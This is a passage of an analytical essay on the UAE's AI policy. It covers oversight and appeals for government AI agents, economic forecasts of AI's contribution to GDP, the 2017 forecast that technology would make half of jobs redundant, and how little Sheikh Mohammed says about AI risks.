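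Models have improved a great deal since then, and the Cabinet's AI advisors draw their recommendations from an approved set of sources, which should make them less likely to invent information. But a system can still misread a law that it has correctly found, and an error in legislation can affect everyone the law covers.

The government's general answer on control is the strategic track's principle, "human leads, AI enables", and the portal limits AI to "authorised tasks". *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, gives reasons to doubt that such principles are enough. Green reviewed 41 policies from various governments and argued that people are mostly unable to do the supervising the policies expect of them. Oversight can then make a poor system look safe and leave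 the blame with the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they adopt a system. The UAE has published no such evidence for its agents.

Appeals are a weaker point. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron argued that automated decisions can deprive people of notice and a real chance to object. She proposed that systems record the facts and rules behind each decision. Such a record would be particularly valuable in the UAE, because an error in data that agencies share could affect someone's access to several services.

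The 2026 announcements describe no way to appeal against an agent's decision and do not specify who is liable for it. The exception is healthcare, where the Cabinet in May approved the drafting of a federal law on AI that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. Nothing similar has followed for visas, licences or taxes.

The programme's pace is also a concern, because it judges ministers by how fast they adopt AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when officials are under pressure to deliver an automated system. It used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the public inquiry, found in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) that officials had pressed on despite legal advice that the scheme needed a change in the law. Robodebt was simple automation,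 not agentic AI, and its main flaw was the rule it applied, but the pressure on its officials is still relevant to the programme.

The UAE says it will introduce agents in phases and assess their performance as it goes. Al Olama also argued at the May retreat that governments that fall behind risk a widening gap in capability. Phasing is a safeguard, provided a minister can report a failed agent and withdraw it without being marked down for slow adoption.

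## Growth beyond oil, jobs and the risks he names

Sheikh Mohammed's economic case for AI is brief. At the launch of the national strategy in October 2017, he said AI applications would generate revenue and bring new opportunities to the national economy, according to Khaleej Times. He placed the strategy within UAE Centennial 2071 and named AI as that plan's main foundation for both government and private business. He did not say how much revenue he expected, from which industries or by when.

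His quoted remarks that day don't mention oil, but Salama reported that one aim of the wider plan, Centennial 2071, is government revenue that relies less on oil. The UAE Government strategy, written under Omar Al Olama, says that developing AI will help the country "diversify its economy". In a press release from the accounting and consulting firm PwC (2018), the firm's economist Richard Boxshall says that investment in AI could help the Middle East "move away from its reliance on oil".

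### Who wanted to celebrate the last barrel

Sheikh Mohammed was planning for an economy without oil well before he had an AI strategy. In January 2016 he attended a retreat on the subject near Dubai with Mohammed bin Zayed, the future president and then crown prince of Abu Dhabi, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid and Mohammed bin Zayed Attend UAE's Post Oil Phase* (2016). He announced the retreat on Twitter and wrote about celebrating the last barrel of oil.

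His tweet credits the line to "my brother Mohammed bin Zayed", as quoted by Darby in *Emir of Dubai to hold ministerial retreat on diversifying economy*. Mohammed bin Zayed, the future president, had asked a summit in Dubai in 2015 whether the country would be sad when it shipped its last barrel of oil, perhaps in 50 years. He answered that it would celebrate if it invested in the right sectors now, according to The National (2023).

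A second well-known phrase, that data is the "oil of the future", appears in the AI strategy and in an unsigned Dubai Media Office text from May 2026, but neither attributes it to him.

AI could also strengthen the oil industry. The strategy makes energy a priority sector, describes the UAE as the world's fifth-largest oil exporter, and forecasts that 85 per cent of AI's gains in oil and gas will come from better performance rather than from replacing workers. If AI made oil cheaper to extract, the economy would grow but might depend more on oil.

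### Where the AED 335 billion comes from

AI could add AED 335 billion (about $91 billion), or 26 per cent, to the UAE's economic output, according to the strategy's own estimate. Al Olama's team used the national accounts to work out what the technology of the time could automate in each industry. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that automation happens "to the full extent it can in each industry".

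The foreword then includes "up to" AED 335 billion in its vision for 2031. By September 2026, Al Bayan was reporting the sum as growth expected by 2031, omitting both the "up to" and the assumption about full automation.

The strategy also cites PwC's forecast that AI would contribute AED 353 billion by 2030, or 13.6 per cent of GDP. PwC used a different method, projecting yearly gains in productivity, and the strategy calls the similarity of the two totals "almost a coincidence". PwC's two numbers imply a GDP of about AED 2.6 trillion in 2030. GDP was AED 1.9 trillion in 2025, according to The National (2026), so the economy would have to grow by more than 6 per cent a year, ignoring any difference in the prices used. It grew by 6.2 per cent in 2025 but only 0.4 per cent in the first half of 2026.

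Ministers still appear to use PwC's 2018 forecast. Mohamed Hassan Alsuwaidi, the investment minister, said in July 2026 that estimates put AI's contribution at nearly 14 per cent of GDP by 2030, according to the Dubai newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026). PwC has since become more cautious about the region as a whole. In 2018 it expected AI to contribute 11 per cent of Middle Eastern GDP in 2030. Its 2025 forecast is a gain of 8.3 per cent by 2035, and only under favourable conditions, according to Gulf News' *AI can add billions of dollars to Middle East economies*. The two models may not be strictly comparable, but the 2018 forecast is no longer current.

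### Why the non-oil share proves little about AI

The UAE has moved away from oil, but the non-oil share of its GDP was already large before the country had an AI strategy. Sheikh Mohammed put the share at 70 per cent before the 2016 retreat, according to EFG Hermes' *Ministerial retreat to focus on an economy beyond oil*. It reached 79.2 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from 78.1 per cent a year earlier, according to Al Bayan's *اقتصاد الإمارات يصل إلى 961.9 مليار درهم خلال النصف الأول* (2026).

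The latest rise in the non-oil share also came mainly from a fall in oil output, which the published figures imply was nearly 5 per cent. If oil output had held steady, the share would have risen only to about 78.4 per cent. Non-oil output grew by 1.8 per cent over the half-year but shrank by 1.1 per cent in the second quarter, when the regional situation hurt tourism, transport and trade.

Finance and insurance grew by 14.8 per cent, or roughly AED 15 billion. The non-oil economy grew by about AED 13.5 billion, so the other non-oil sectors combined shrank slightly. Information and communications, the sector closest to AI, grew by 7.3 per cent but isn't among the five largest non-oil sectors.

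Banks use AI, and some of their growth may come from it. These accounts can't show how much, because they record what each industry produced and not which tools it used. Building a new data centre adds to construction output, whether or not anyone later becomes more productive by using it. Growth can also lead to more AI use, since growing companies have more money to spend on it. To show that AI caused the growth, economists would need to compare output per worker between firms that adopted it and similar firms that didn't.

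Dubai's economy shrank by 2.3 per cent in the same six months, despite growth in finance and healthcare, according to The National's *Dubai's economy reaches Dh473bn in first half of 2026* (2026). Because Dubai depends on visitors and trade instead of oil, a regional war threatens its economy in different ways, and high use of AI did not remove that risk.

The digital economy's share of GDP would be a closer test, but the official figure is old. The UAE government's *What is digital economy?*, a page dated July 2026, still gives 9.7 per cent as of April 2022, with a target of 19.4 per cent within ten years. The OECD's *Harnessing FDI for the UAE's digital transformation and skills development* describes the target as a rise from 12 to 20 per cent of *non-oil* GDP by 2030. The starting points are roughly consistent, because 9.7 per cent of GDP is about 12 per cent of non-oil GDP, but the targets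 differ. At today's non-oil share, 19.4 per cent of GDP would be more than 24 per cent of non-oil GDP. Even a new figure would include a lot of ordinary software and online shopping.

Sheikh Mohammed does not always attribute growth to AI. When non-oil foreign trade rose 13.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, he credited "the effectiveness of our development choices" and the world's confidence in the country, according to Gulf News' *First-half trade rises 13.1 per cent as non-oil exports climb*. In November he reported AED 177 billion of foreign direct investment for 2025 alongside his AI announcements, but presented it as a separate achievement.

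### Abu Dhabi's data centres and Dubai's companies

PwC puts AI-related investment in the UAE at more than AED 543 billion up to the end of 2025, as Al Bayan reported in September. This figure is spending, so it can't be added to the forecasts of earnings from AI.

The largest projects are in Abu Dhabi, not in Dubai, the emirate Sheikh Mohammed rules. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building an AI campus there with a planned data-centre capacity of up to 5 gigawatts. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, announced six new models in September 2026, the largest with 375 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Sheikh Mohammed's federal policies may help such projects, but the UAE's president rules Abu Dhabi.

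His own contribution in Dubai is aimed at the companies that use AI. In May 2026 Crown Prince Hamdan launched a plan, on his father's directives, to move the emirate's private sector to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office lists three kinds of help:

- training for all the business councils affiliated with the Dubai Chamber of Commerce
- incubators for new companies that build agentic AI
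- dedicated funds to support the change

The plan takes its two-year deadline from the federal programme but has no equivalent of the 50 per cent target. The announcement doesn't give the size of the funds or define what a company must do to count as having made the move. The 100 AI assistants that the crown prince promised in June are easier to count, but that count wouldn't show whether the 295,000 companies that could have access to them actually use them.

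Sheikh Mohammed can order a ministry to adopt AI and mark down its minister for being slow, but a private company will adopt it if it is profitable. The Dubai plan is therefore gentler and, in one respect, a better test of AI's usefulness, since firms that keep paying for AI agents after the subsidies end presumably find them useful. The business leaders quoted in the announcement all praise the plan, and one expects it to make Dubai's businesses a leading model for "decision-making AI" within two years.

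Many larger firms already use AI. Al Bayan reported that in a PwC survey of chief executives in the UAE, 45 per cent said they used it in areas such as sales and customer service, and 38 per cent had built it into their products and services. The survey is probably not a good guide to AI use in family-run shops.

### "Half of existing jobs"

On 19 October 2017, while handing out portfolios in the new Cabinet, Sheikh Mohammed made his boldest forecast about technology, saying that advanced technology would create new jobs and "make half of existing jobs redundant within just 10 years". Both Salama and Gulf News' *UAE looking for a technological leap* quote the sentence. The forecast covers advanced technology in general, not only AI, and does not specify whether the jobs are in the UAE or worldwide.

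The forecast runs to October 2027 and, taken literally, will almost certainly prove wrong. No large economy has come close to losing half of its 2017 jobs to technology. If millions of existing jobs were about to disappear, employers would surely be advertising for different skills. In the UAE, the share of job advertisements that ask for AI skills rose from about 1 per cent in 2021 to only 3.2 per cent in 2025, according to Al Bayan. Even in technology, media and telecoms it was just under 10 per cent.

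His claim is more plausible if "redundant" means that a machine *could* do the work. The AI strategy cites a McKinsey study which found that existing technology could automate about 43 per cent of work activities in the UAE, and AI can do far more office work now than it could then. But an activity is only part of a job, so someone whose software does 43 per cent of the work may do more of the rest. Employers also don't automate everything they could.

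Unemployment figures may also be a poor guide in the UAE. Most workers there are foreigners, and the strategy notes that many hold visas tied to their jobs. When such a worker loses a job to AI and goes home, the loss shows up as a departure rather than as unemployment.

When the strategy appeared, about 70 per cent of employed Emiratis worked in the public sector. The strategy warned that automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and administrative support, about 125,000 of them held by Emiratis. In a 2016 survey, 54 per cent of Emirati workers named administration as their ideal future role. The April 2026 plan to move half of federal operations to AI agents would therefore automate work that many citizens do and want.

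Sheikh Mohammed has responded with training from the start. The minister who received the advanced skills portfolio in 2017 also took charge of the federal human resources authority, so that "national talent" would be ready. The 2026 programme for 80,000 federal employees continues this approach, but teaches people to work with AI agents in their current jobs. It would help a clerk whose job disappears much less than one whose job changes. A clerk who lost their job would probably have to look for work in the private sector, and the OECD finds that differences in job quality between the two sectors hold back such moves.

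His forecast was still useful as a warning, even though its number was unreliable, because it gave officials a reason to take retraining seriously nine years before the government began handing work to AI agents.

### What he says about harm

Sheikh Mohammed says much less about other dangers. Khaleej Times reports that the 2017 strategy promised a legal framework with "the safest standards" for people and machines working together, but it does not attribute the wording to him. His May 2025 post on AI lessons for schools, as reported in Al Amir's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI as mandatory subject in UAE schools*, lists "risks" after data, algorithms and applications but names no particular risk.

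His posts of 25 November 2026, as published by Al Bayan, cover faster services, readiness for future technology and foreign investment. Their closest reference to risk is the description of FedAI as "secure".

He does not mention misuse, surveillance, loss of human control or catastrophe in any of these statements. They are a small part of what he has said since 2017, and he may have raised such dangers elsewhere. Still, the launches of a national strategy and a new school subject were natural occasions to warn of them.

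He may leave speaking on the matter to Al Olama, his AI minister. The strategy required the UAE's AI council to review ethics, cybersecurity and "global risks from AI". The government brought more than 100 experts to Dubai in February 2018 to discuss how to govern AI, and it wanted to help France set up an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Al Olama has also warned publicly of an AI disaster.

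But he has also delegated the agentic AI programme, to Al Gergawi and Mansour bin Zayed, and he still posts about it frequently. Delegation alone therefore doesn't explain why he talks about adoption and not about danger. A more critical reading is that risk matters less to him. The way he assesses ministers supports this, because speed in applying the new standards counts and the published criteria don't mention avoiding harm. Officials who want to please him will notice that he keeps returning to adoption.

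Leaving risk to a minister also works better for some dangers than for others. Al Olama can warn the United Nations about "tyrannical AI" without harming his own government, but he is in a much weaker position to question how that government watches its residents. The strategy published under his name lists facial recognition to detect tired drivers among the government's achievements, and treats privacy as a concern for a secure data system to manage. Any federal limits on state surveillance would have to come from someone with more authority than the minister for AI.
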